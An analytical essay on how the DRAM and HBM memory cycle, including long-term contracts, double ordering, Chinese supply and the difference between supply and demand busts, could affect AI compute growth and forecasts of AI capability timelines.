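Nam reports in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026) that SK Hynix has similar agreements with 14 major customers, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. IntuitionLabs puts Samsung's coverage at about 70% of its memory production through 2031, and Micron expects its 26 agreements to bring in more than 35% of its revenue through 2030. Weighted by each company's share of DRAM revenue, the agreements cover about 48% of the market. The three figures measure slightly different things (capacity, production and revenue), but TrendForce also finds that price ceilings apply to nearly half of the memory customers buy.

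Hsiao (2026) writes in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* that boom and bust is giving way "for now" to something closer to a contracted business. The contracts could make the swings larger in the uncontracted half of the market. For example, a customer might need 100 units of memory and have contracted for 50. If its needs fall to 80, it still has to buy the 50, so it cuts its other purchases from 50 to 30. Its total demand falls by 20%, but its demand in the part of the market where prices can move freely falls by 40%.

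SK Hynix goes further and says its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029. But that includes quantities it is still negotiating, which customers can reduce without penalty. The company considers these quantities very likely to become orders.

### Double ordering

Deposits make it expensive for customers to order memory they don't need, so the contracts should include less excess than the orders of 2021 did. Orders outside the contracts have no such protection. After signing their long-term agreements, North American cloud companies ordered additional server modules, and those orders were the main reason that contract prices rose in the third quarter of 2026. The companies may need all of these modules, or they may be stockpiling some of them, which would reduce their later purchases.

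SK Hynix said that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. Some of those customers have presumably asked Samsung and Micron for the same memory. The gap between spot and contract prices gives them another reason to order more than they need. In September a 36 GB stack of HBM3E cost about $2,100 on the spot market and a reported $300 to $400 under long-term agreements, so a customer with a contract would risk little by ordering a few extra stacks. If the spot price collapsed, customers would no longer have that reason to over-order, and some of the orders would disappear.

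Memory makers use these requests to plan factories. A maker with firm contracts for half its output still has to guess how much of the demand for the other half is real, and that guess matters more when the maker is about to fill a new building with equipment.

### Chinese makers

Restraint among three companies works only if a fourth does not take the sales they give up. New entrants have upset this industry before. Taiwanese makers expanded with borrowed money before the crash of 2007 and 2008, and Korean makers had done much the same in the 1990s. Lichtenberg reports that Stifel analyst Brian Chin lists "irrational pricing from new entrants" among the risks to Micron.

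The most likely candidate is CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, which has state backing. TrendForce's figures for the third quarter of 2026 imply that makers other than the three largest and Taiwan's Nanya, Winbond and PSMC earned about $19 billion in DRAM revenue, nearly 10% of the world total. CXMT probably earned most of that. In the earlier example, a maker with 10% of the market gained revenue by expanding while Samsung lost it. A state-backed company may also keep expanding after it stops making money, if its owners care more about a domestic supply of chips than about profit.

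Suppose that Chinese makers have 10% of world supply and double their output between 2026 and 2028, while all other makers increase theirs by about half. World supply in 2028 would be about 3% higher than if the Chinese makers had grown at the same rate as the rest. That would turn the small shortfall Goldman forecasts for 2028 into a surplus of about 2%. A surplus of that size would not by itself cause a crash like that of 2008, but it could bring the downturn forward by a year.

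The extra Chinese memory would mostly be ordinary DRAM, because US export controls restrict the equipment Chinese makers can buy for advanced processes, and HBM is harder to make and qualify. Chinese supply would therefore affect AI chips indirectly. If cheap Chinese memory filled more of the world's phones and PCs, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron could move wafers from those products to HBM. They would have a stronger reason to do so than in 2026, when ordinary DRAM was about as profitable as HBM.

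## What a memory bust would do to AI compute

A memory glut in 2028 or 2029 would hurt memory makers, but it could speed up or slow the growth of AI compute, depending on its cause. If makers build too many factories while AI companies keep buying (a supply bust), memory becomes cheap and plentiful, and compute can grow faster. If AI companies cut their spending (a demand bust), they buy fewer accelerators and less memory, which both lowers memory prices and slows compute growth.

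Price alone does not distinguish a supply bust from a demand bust. Suppose makers ship 100 units of memory at $10 each. The price might fall to $6 in either bust, but makers might ship 115 units in a supply bust and 95 in a demand bust. A forecast that memory prices will crash in 2028 therefore has to specify the kind of bust before it can be used to forecast compute.

A supply bust would help AI companies more now than it would have a few years ago. SemiAnalysis estimates that memory's share of cloud companies' capex rose from 8% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. If memory prices halved, a fixed budget would have bought about 4% more equipment at the 2023 share and would buy 18% more at the 2026 share (1 / 0.85). This is an upper estimate because Nvidia might keep part of the saving and long-term agreements have price floors. Buyers also cannot spend the saving on more accelerators if TSMC has no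 spare wafers, though they could put more memory in each machine.

### The slump of 2022 and 2023

In January 2023, Fortune's *Memory chip sector suffering rout despite vows to escape boom bust cycle* reported that memory inventories had more than tripled, to three or four months of supply, and cited a projection that memory makers would together lose a record $5 billion that year. They lost about $23 billion, although that total includes Samsung's other chip businesses. The figures below come from NECN, Samsung (2024), SK hynix (2024), KED Global's *SK Hynix to halve investment after posting first quarterly loss in decade* and Micron.

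| | Operating loss in 2023 | Investment in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung (all chips) | 14.88 trillion won (about $11 billion) | 48.4 trillion won |
| SK Hynix | 7.73 trillion won (about $6 billion) | Planned at less than half of 2022's 19 trillion won |
| Micron (year to August) | $5.7 billion | $7.0 billion, down from $12.0 billion |

All three cut production. Samsung had said it would not, but in April it announced its first publicised cut since 1998, according to Asia News Network's *Samsung reduces chip deficit in Q4 on DRAM recovery*.

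Yet Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions to AI compute grew roughly sixfold in 2023. SK Hynix's HBM3 sales grew more than fivefold that year, despite the company's huge loss.

AI used so little of the world's memory that the slump did not slow it. In 2023, HBM made up only 2% of DRAM capacity in bits (TrendForce, *HBM Prices to Increase by 5–10% in 2025*, 2024) and about 8.4% of DRAM revenue (Wu, *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%*, 2024). The glut was in memory for phones, PCs and ordinary servers. HBM was a small enough product that makers could expand it while they cut everything else, and Samsung spent part of its 2023 budget on HBM capacity. TrendForce expected HBM output in bits to more than triple in 2024 (Wu, 2024).

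Cheap memory probably did little to cause the AI boom. In 2024 HBM still cost about five times as much per bit as DDR5, and companies were buying chips in response to ChatGPT. The episode is good evidence that AI compute can grow during a slump in phone and PC memory. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of an HBM glut, and almost no evidence about the effects of a fall in AI spending, since AI spending was rising at the time.

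### How the 2023 cuts contributed to the shortage

DIGITIMES reported that Micron planned to cut its spending on wafer-making equipment by more than half in fiscal 2023 and to cut it again in fiscal 2024, even though its construction spending would rise. The research firm Gartner expected the industry's capital spending on DRAM in 2023 to be the lowest in seven years, according to Evertiq.

Memory makers stayed cautious after prices recovered. In January 2024 SK Hynix reported its first quarterly profit in a year and said it would minimize any increase in capex. Its chief financial officer, Kim Woo-hyun, said the company did not intend to create another glut, according to Daum's *SK hynix swings to profit, remains cautious on facilities investment*. By then, AI companies were buying accelerators as fast as Nvidia could supply them.

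Evertiq estimates that restarting idle production takes about five months, so production cuts alone would not explain a shortage in 2026. Lost investment matters more, because makers can restart only the lines they have already equipped.

Even so, the growth of HBM would have reduced the supply of ordinary DRAM without any cuts. TrendForce expected HBM's share of DRAM bits to rise from 2% in 2023 to over 10% in 2025. Each bit of HBM takes twice the capacity of an ordinary bit, according to SemiWiki, or about three times, according to Chiam and colleagues. If the number of wafers and the density of each product had stayed the same, output of ordinary DRAM would have fallen by 15% to 20%. Makers needed new capacity just to keep that output level, and they had stopped adding much.

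### Why AI spending matters more to memory now

In 2023, a 20% cut in HBM orders would have removed 0.4% of the demand for DRAM bits. According to IDC, AI orders and supply agreements took up about half of all DRAM and flash capacity by late 2026. If AI companies accounted for all of that half and cut their purchases by 20%, total demand would fall by about 10%. Goldman Sachs estimates the 2026 shortage at about 4%, so a 10% drop in demand would turn it into a surplus.

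AI companies could also buy less memory while their computing power was still growing fast. Each accelerator comes with its own memory, so demand for HBM depends much more on how many accelerators companies add in a year than on how many they already run. At recent growth rates, companies would add 33 million H100e in 2026, bringing the world's stock to 53 million. If the stock then grew by half in 2027, to about 80 million, they would add only 27 million. HBM orders would fall by about a fifth if memory per H100e stayed the same.

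This is a problem for IDC's argument that AI demand for memory compounds. Existing services can keep running on memory companies have already bought, so memory purchases compound only if use keeps growing at about the same rate.

Phone and PC makers would buy some of the surplus memory, but they might take a year or more to redesign products and win back customers.

### From a spending cut to the next shortage

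Cloud companies would probably first cancel memory orders outside their long-term agreements and use up their inventory. Prices would then fall, and memory makers would lose the cash they need to invest. In the last slump, Micron's operating cash flow fell from $15.2 billion in fiscal 2022 to $1.6 billion in fiscal 2023, far less than the $12 billion it had been investing each year.

Memory makers would then delay new equipment, as Micron did in 2023, and leave new buildings partly empty. If these cuts reduced DRAM output growth from a planned 20% a year to 5% for two years, output would end up 23% lower than planned (1.05² / 1.20² ≈ 0.77). If AI spending had meanwhile returned to its old path, the industry would face a far larger shortage than in 2026.

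In the last cycle, the shortage came two to three years after memory makers cut investment. Micron cut its investment plans in late 2022, SemiAnalysis began warning of a shortage in late 2024, and contract prices jumped at the end of 2025. On that schedule, a fall in AI spending in 2028 could lead to a memory shortage around 2030 or 2031. Micron and SK Hynix plan to hold finished buildings in reserve, which could shorten the shortage.

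A supply bust would also lead memory makers to cut investment. Still-growing AI demand would absorb the surplus sooner, so the next shortage could arrive earlier. AI companies would then lose some of the compute they had gained from cheap memory.

### What the installed chips would still do

A demand bust would slow the growth of compute, but the chips already in data centres would keep working. The table starts from 53 million H100e at the end of 2026, of which 33 million were added that year, and does not subtract retired chips.

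| Additions in 2027 | H100e added | Stock at the end of 2027 | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow 2.5-fold | 83 million | 136 million | 2.6x |
| Stay the same | 33 million | 86 million | 1.6x |
| Fall by half | 17 million | 70 million | 1.3x |
| Stop completely | 0 | 53 million | None |

Even if companies bought half as many chips as in 2026, the world would have about 30% more AI compute a year later, though only about half as much as the trend implies.

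Owners would have little reason to switch chips off. An accelerator, like a memory factory, is worth running as long as it earns more than it costs to run, whatever its owner paid for it. If an H100 and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, power costs about 11 cents an hour. The median rental price for chips of its age was $1.60 an hour in November 2026. Rents could fall by three-quarters, to 40 cents, and still cover the electricity more than three times over, leaving something for staff and repairs. If an owner went bankrupt, its creditors would want to rent out the chips or sell them to someone who would.

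AI labs that still had money could then rent more compute for the same budget, which would help with research, but labs that had lost their funding could not rent more even at the lower prices.

A long halt would eventually shrink the stock of installed chips. SiliconANGLE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (2026) puts the replacement cycle for data-centre hardware at roughly three to six years. But most installed chips are new. Epoch AI notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if no chip ever wore out. Even on a three-year cycle, chips sold in 2026 would not be due for replacement until 2029.

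### Commitments that buyers cannot easily cut

Cloud companies and labs have committed much of their spending years in advance. OpenAI has reportedly agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over five years from 2027. SiliconANGLE puts OpenAI's total commitments at $600 billion to $665 billion through 2030, which is many times its annual revenue, and the company is still losing cash.

Oracle has to build the data centres before it can collect on its contracts. It spent $55.7 billion on capex in fiscal 2026, and its free cash flow was about minus $24 billion. Its credit rating is close to the bottom of investment grade. Customers have signed contracts worth $638 billion, but Oracle expects only about 12% of that, or $77 billion, to become revenue within a year.

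These commitments make a small drop in AI demand less likely to reduce compute, because buyers have to keep paying and suppliers keep delivering. They also make a large drop more abrupt. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would lose revenue it needs to repay its own debts, and lenders might also refuse to finance other data centres. Orders for chips could then stop within a few months.

Expensive memory adds to this risk by forcing buyers to borrow more. Zafar reports that the memory spending UBS forecasts for 2026 is pushing hyperscalers back to the capital markets to fund their projects. The memory shortage could therefore contribute to a cut in spending, which would end the shortage.

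Take-or-pay contracts for memory could also make a budget cut reduce compute by more. Suppose a cloud company spends $100, including $15 on memory it has to buy under contract. If it cuts its budget by 20%, to $80, its spending on everything else has to fall by 24%, from $85 to $65. The company would then be paying for memory it could not fully use, so it would presumably try to resell some or renegotiate the contract.

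### Telling the two busts apart

SiliconANGLE proposes watching whether bits shipped keep growing when memory prices fall. If they do, customers are absorbing the new supply. If shipments stall, supply is probably growing faster than useful demand. The table extends this to other signs.

| | Supply bust | Demand bust |
|---|---|---|
| Price of memory | Falls | Falls |
| Bits shipped for AI | Keep growing fast | Stall or fall |
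| Orders for accelerators and packaging | Hold up or grow | Fall, and delivery times shorten |
| Inventories | Build up mainly at memory makers | Build up at cloud companies and chip designers too |
| Installed chips | Stay busy | Sit idle more often, and rents fall |

The rule about price and bits would have given a false alarm in 2023 if applied to all memory. Micron's average DRAM price fell by nearly half and it shipped fewer bits, even though AI was booming. Phones and PCs dominated the total then, so the useful figures are shipments of HBM and server DRAM. Bit shipments can also stall because makers are holding back supply. In October 2026 Han reported that makers were restricting shipments while price growth slowed, which would look like weak demand to anyone who checked only price and volume.

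Inventories help settle such cases because they stay low when supply is short and build up when customers stop buying. Write-downs can make the build-up look smaller in the accounts. Micron's inventories rose from $6.7 billion to $8.4 billion in fiscal 2023, even after it wrote down their value by $1.8 billion.

How much installed chips are used is the most direct evidence of AI demand, but cloud companies publish little about it. Rental prices are easier to find but harder to interpret, because they can also fall when a better chip comes out. SiliconANGLE considers lower rents a warning only if chips are also being used less. Chips waiting for electricity earn nothing because of construction delays, whereas idle chips in a powered data centre mean that customers do not want them at the current price.

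In late 2026, these signs did not suggest either kind of DRAM bust. Contract prices were still rising, other buyers had taken up the cancelled orders, and rents for new accelerators were high.

In TrendForce's weaker scenario, DRAM prices first fall in late 2027, after a sharp cut in server purchases. That would be a demand bust, and compute additions would probably already be slowing. In its main forecast, prices first fall in early 2028, and the implications for compute are less clear. The fall could come from added supply, since several new factories are due to open that year. But it could also come from weaker demand, since TrendForce cites buyers' doubts about data-centre construction and financing.

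## How far memory swings would move capability timelines

A memory shock affects AI timelines by changing how much compute exists at a given date. Forecasters can express the lost compute as a delay, the extra time the world takes to reach the stock it would have had on trend. A bad year for memory causes a delay of months, which grows to years only if compute keeps growing more slowly afterwards.

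### Turning lost compute into lost time

Suppose the world has 20 million H100e, roughly the total sold by the end of 2025, and the stock triples every year. Companies would have to add 40 million in the next year to reach 60 million. If an HBM shortage halves those additions, the stock reaches only 40 million, too small by a factor of 1.5. The delay is the time that normal growth needs to make up that factor:

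$$\text{delay} = \frac{\ln(\text{trend stock} / \text{actual stock})}{\ln(\text{yearly growth})} = \frac{\ln 1.5}{\ln 3} \approx 0.37 \text{ years}$$

If the compute stock doubles instead of tripling in one year, the delay is about 4.4 months. Even in this shortage, companies would add about 1.5 times as much compute as they did in 2025. If the same happens the next year, the stock reaches 80 million instead of 180 million, and the delay grows to about 9 months.

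The delay can also shrink, depending on what happens after the shortage. The table gives figures, in millions of H100e, for two possible recoveries from a single bad year.

| | Trend | Stock triples again from its lower level | Additions return to their old path |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| After 2 years | 180 | 120 | 160 |
| After 3 years | 540 | 360 | 520 |
| Delay after 3 years | – | 4.4 months | About 2 weeks |

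If the factories existed all along and makers had used the wafers for something else, additions could return to their old path. The loss would then stay fixed at 20 million H100e, which soon becomes small compared with the total. If makers had cancelled factories, additions would stay below their old path and the delay would last. Extra supply can erase the delay completely, which in this example would take additions of 140 million H100e in the second year instead of 120 million.

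The same formula gives delays for several of the shocks discussed earlier. Each row uses the growth rate of its own trend. For the two HBM rows, which come from the estimates based on Dean's forecast, the rate is about 2.3-fold a year.

| Shock | Stock compared with trend | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Additions in 2026 a fifth lower | 47 million instead of 53 million | 1.5 months |
| HBM grows slowly in 2026 and quickly in 2027, with the same total growth | 91 million instead of 97 million | 1 month |
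| HBM grows 1.3-fold instead of 1.65-fold in both years | 71 million instead of 97 million | 4.5 months |
| Additions in 2027 stay at their 2026 level | 86 million instead of 136 million | 6 months |
| Additions in 2027 fall by half | 70 million instead of 136 million | 8.5 months |
| No additions in 2027 | 53 million instead of 136 million | 12 months |

A pause in chip purchases delays capability timelines by at most the length of the pause if old chips keep running and growth then returns to its usual rate.

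### A cycle or a lower growth rate

A permanent fall in the growth rate is much more serious, because the delay keeps growing. The table compares a stock that triples every year with one that doubles.

| Increase in compute stock | Time at 3x a year | Time at 2x a year | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.1 years | 3.3 years | 15 months |
| 100-fold | 4.2 years | 6.6 years | 29 months |
| 1,000-fold | 6.3 years | 10.0 years | 44 months |

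Repeated shortages fall between these cases. If the stock triples and doubles in alternate years, it grows about 2.4-fold a year on average, and a 100-fold increase takes 11 months longer than it would on trend.

After one bad year, a forecaster cannot easily tell a cycle from a lasting slowdown, because the stock has doubled in both cases. The reasons for the shortage are a better guide. Packaging delays or a failed HBM product would probably be temporary, but slow progress in DRAM density would last. AI chip designers can no longer offset it by buying a larger share of HBM, since they already buy over 90%.

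A lack of funding could also cause a lasting slowdown. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, argues that funding cannot sustain the current pace of scaling beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Without that success, it would take until about 2050 to repeat this decade's growth in the compute used for pretraining, the main stage of training on large amounts of text. Expensive memory would then matter mainly because each dollar would buy less compute.

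### Why the leading labs may feel less

The most capable models come from a few labs, and those labs can increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, a 17-fold increase over two years. The world's stock was growing about threefold a year. Labs can also increase their share quickly by renting data centres. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

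Suppose a shortage cuts growth in the world's compute from threefold to twofold for a year, and OpenAI's share still rises by a third. OpenAI's compute then grows 2.7-fold instead of fourfold, a delay of 3.5 months. To avoid any delay, OpenAI would have to double its share that year, from about a tenth of the world's compute to about a fifth. That would be expensive but possible for a company that can outbid others.

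This option will not last. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute between them and grow a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If other labs grow as quickly, they reach the limit of world supply sooner. The top five labs used about 6 million of the roughly 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025, and at the same relative pace they would need the entire world supply by the middle of 2029.

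From then on, the labs' compute could grow only as fast as chip production, so a shortage would hurt them more. If two labs held 80% of the world's compute and the total doubled, their compute would grow only 2.5-fold even if they took every remaining chip. In the next year of shortage, it could grow no faster than the world's. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth at that point would require AI capex to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

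Labs can also protect research by serving fewer customers. A lab might expect 60 units of compute, half for research and training and half for customers, but get only 40. It could still use 30 units for research and training by cutting customers' compute from 30 units to 10. It would lose much of the revenue that pays for its chips, so it could not do this for long. Epoch AI similarly argues that labs could keep expanding training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving them a larger fraction of total compute.

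### A model of compute and task length

The delays described so far are in compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) converts compute into capability using the time horizon, a measure developed by the evaluation group METR. An AI agent has a 50% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

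Their model has two equations:

$$Y = F(A \times C), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is algorithmic efficiency, which measures how much more a lab gets from the same compute by using better methods. E is the compute used for experiments, β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ describes how strongly experiments contribute to progress. If E grows steadily, A eventually grows at λ/β times E's rate. A slowdown in compute therefore reduces capability through both smaller training runs and slower improvement in methods.

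Whitfill and colleagues then combined the observations that horizons and compute had both grown exponentially. If training and experimental compute keep growing together, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate also halves the horizon's. In the earlier example, compute doubles in a year instead of tripling, which is 63% as much growth on a log scale (ln 2 / ln 3). The horizon therefore also loses 37% of a year's progress, or 4.4 months.

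As a check, they looked at two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which models of different sizes use nearly the same methods. A single straight-line slope on logarithmic axes explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within each group of results, and 95% after they adjusted for some models that had too little training data for their size. The trend levelled off somewhat at the top, and two families are a small sample.

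OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported in September 2025, imply that its compute will grow at about the usual rate until 2028 and then more slowly. When the model uses these projections, one-month tasks at 50% reliability arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they arrive seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If the levelling off is real, the delays are longer still, and one-week tasks arrive seven years late instead of two.

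These delays of several years come from a lasting slowdown, so they do not apply to an ordinary memory cycle. The model also assumes that experimental compute alone determines how fast methods improve, which rules out rapid progress driven by AI researchers on a fixed number of chips. Adding human researchers, with the values Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI's staff, shortens the 4.4-month delay only a little, to about 3.7 months.

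Events since then do not fit strict proportionality very well. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, points out that horizons have doubled every four months since mid-2024. Growth in world compute did not speed up to match, and neither did growth in OpenAI's compute, which quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Better training methods, or a shift of compute towards reinforcement learning, could explain the difference. If something other than total compute causes much of the progress, a given loss of compute should delay capabilities less than the model implies.

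### Whether better methods need more compute

Forecasters often multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. If a shortage leaves the compute stock smaller by a factor of 1.5 but doesn't affect algorithms, tenfold growth makes up the loss in 2.1 months (ln 1.5 / ln 10 years). That is less than half the delay in compute itself.

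The rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates from 3x a year for pretraining to 10x a year for all stages of model development. With compute tripling each year, the delay is 2.2 months at the lower rate and 1.4 months at the higher one.

The delays would be that short only if algorithms kept improving at the same rate with fewer chips, and there are good reasons to doubt that. About 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. With less compute, researchers have to run fewer or smaller experiments.

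Some methods also help only at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from small models one at a time and found that most saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain, well below the 21.7-fold gain from multiplying the separate effects.

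The gain from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, with transformers grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the researchers demanded better performance, which takes more compute. Extrapolating to 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency, 88% of which (on a logarithmic scale) came from switching to transformers and better balancing model size and data. If future methods also help more when there is more compute, a compute shortage will make algorithmic progress look slower even if researchers have just as many ideas. But the experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and the other improvements they tested worked about equally well at every scale.

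Labs might also replace scarce chips with more research labour, especially as AI does more of the work. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily they can do this and gets opposite answers from two models. In the first, compute and labour are strong substitutes. In the second, which accounts for experiments having to grow with the largest models, extra labour is almost useless without extra compute. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

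Recent evidence from Anthropic has started a debate on the same point. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on unusually close access to the company, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR as finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.

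Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR did not rule out faster growth in experimental compute. A lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, twice the usual experimental compute makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast. If the relationship also holds in reverse, halving experimental compute for a year would slow progress by about a fifth, a delay of a little over two months.

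### Forecasts that model compute

Some 2026 forecasts treat compute as a separate input, so a forecaster could replace its smooth curve with a cycle. One of the simplest is METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Its central equation describes how fast algorithmic efficiency S improves:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta}$$

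L is human labour, f is the fraction of research tasks that AI has automated, and C is compute. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and β again represents ideas getting harder to find over time. Automation rises with effective compute, C × S, so compute contributes both to research directly and to the AI systems that help with it.

METR assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then gradually slows. In a rough calculation using the middle of each parameter range, a lasting 1.5-fold shortfall in compute delays capabilities by about 2 months at first, when it has affected only training. The delay rises to about 4 months over the next few years as the lost experiments slow algorithmic progress. This is close to the range from the separate estimates above.

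The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*, is more detailed, with 33 parameters by METR's count. It predicts when AI will fully automate coding and then other AI research, and it allows for slower compute growth as chip production, investment or energy reaches its limits. A summer 2026 update added a simulation of the leading lab's training run, partly to predict the effect of policies that would restrict compute. The simulation could also represent a memory shortage. But the compute inputs had not changed since December 2025, and one of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, had since come to expect higher AI capex. The inputs therefore missed most of the increase in budgets as well as the rise in memory prices.

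### Adding a memory cycle to a forecast

A forecaster could add a memory cycle by simulating many possible futures. For each year, the calculation needs two limits on compute additions, what suppliers can build and what buyers can afford:

$$\text{additions} = \min\left(\text{supply},\; \frac{\text{budget}}{\text{cost per H100e} \times (1 - m + mp)}\right)$$

Here m is memory's usual share of the cost and p is the price of memory relative to its usual level. If memory makes up 30% of the cost (m = 0.3) and its price doubles (p = 2), each H100e costs 30% more. This increase reduces compute only when the budget is the tighter limit.

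The simulation also needs a shortage of random length, say one to three years as in past cycles, and a downturn that becomes more likely as the boom goes on. The probabilities below are invented and cover the next several years. A "short year" is one in which the stock doubles instead of tripling.

| Short years | Probability | Delay in compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | None |
| One | 30% | 4.4 months |
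| Two | 20% | 9 months |
| Three | 10% | 13 months |

The average delay and its standard deviation are both 4.4 months. These probabilities are probably too pessimistic, since HBM was scarce in 2025 and the stock still tripled. For the same reason, a forecaster should not subtract the whole average from a measured trend that already includes a shortage. Only a shortage worse than those in the past data should lower the forecast.

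Suppose everything else in a timeline forecast has a standard deviation of 36 months. If the memory cycle is independent of the rest, adding its standard deviation of 4.4 months raises the total to √(36² + 4.4²), or about 36.3 months, an increase of less than 1%.

The same AI demand affects both memory prices and investment in compute, so a simulation can't treat them as independent. Wiblin notes that the rental price of an H100 rose 50% between December 2025 and July 2026 while the world's available compute was tripling every year. A simulation that always paired high prices with slow compute growth would get this period wrong. Simulations also need to model supply busts and demand busts separately, because only a demand bust reduces orders for accelerators.

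The correlation between memory delays and other delays could make the forecast wider or narrower. If AI progress disappoints, investors may cut spending and slow it further, which makes late dates later. If progress is unusually fast, demand for chips may cause a memory shortage that slows it. A correlation of 0.5 raises the standard deviation from 36 months to 38.4, while a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 34. Either change is several times as large as the effect of adding a memory cycle independent of other delays, so a forecaster should spend more effort on the link with AI demand than on the length of a shortage.

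Whitfill and colleagues released a web app that converts any path of compute into a path of time horizons, so a forecaster could use it to turn the simulated compute into capability. The app accepts either dollars or computing operations. The dollar option assumes that compute per dollar improves at its 2018–2025 rate, so a forecast with changing memory prices should use operations.

### Memory compared with other uncertainties

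Other assumptions move timeline forecasts much further. In the AI Futures Project's model, for example, one parameter describes whether each doubling of the time horizon becomes easier than the last. METR found that changing it could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. New evidence can also shift forecasts quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the same milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months.

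*TasteVal* (2026) studied how well AI systems choose and design experiments. As another comparison, putting its estimate of how fast this skill improves into the AI Futures Project's model moved the median date of superintelligence from 2030.5 to 2028.9.

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| One year of halved compute additions | About 1 to 4 months later |
| Two such years | About 3 to 9 months later |
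| Kokotajlo's revision in early 2026 | More than a year earlier |
| *TasteVal*'s estimate of AI research skill | 1.6 years earlier |
| Compute growth falls permanently from 3x to 2x a year | Nearly 2.5 years later for a 100-fold increase in compute |
| OpenAI's projected slowdown, in Whitfill and colleagues' model | 4 years later for one-month tasks |
| The time-horizon parameter in the AI Futures Project's model | Up to 21 years |

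A delay of a few months still changes the odds of reaching a milestone by a fixed date. In *TasteVal*'s calculation, moving the median by 1.6 years changed the probability of superintelligence before 2030 from 46% to 69%. At that rate, a 4.4-month delay would lower the probability by about five percentage points. That could matter to a government planning for 2030, but it is small compared with the disagreement between forecasters. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance that AI would automate coding by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that this would take until after 2085.

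No compute path can capture all the uncertainty in capability timelines, either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, credits compute-based models with using measurable quantities. It also points out that some of these models assume how much compute human-level AI requires, and that better algorithms may matter more than hardware. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that progress over the previous 18 months exceeded most forecasters' expectations. It did so even though HBM was scarce for much of that time.

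A memory cycle can delay a milestone only if it comes first. According to Tadepalli, the AI Futures Project's forecasters see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top human experts at nearly all mental work by the end of 2027. If it does, a memory downturn in 2028 would come too late to delay it, and only the present shortage would matter. Tadepalli thinks such an early date is unlikely, partly because AI may improve more slowly outside AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, which leaves time for a downturn but perhaps not for the shortage after it. METR's median date for automating 99% of AI research is in 2032, late enough for a glut, a cut in investment and another shortage to happen first.
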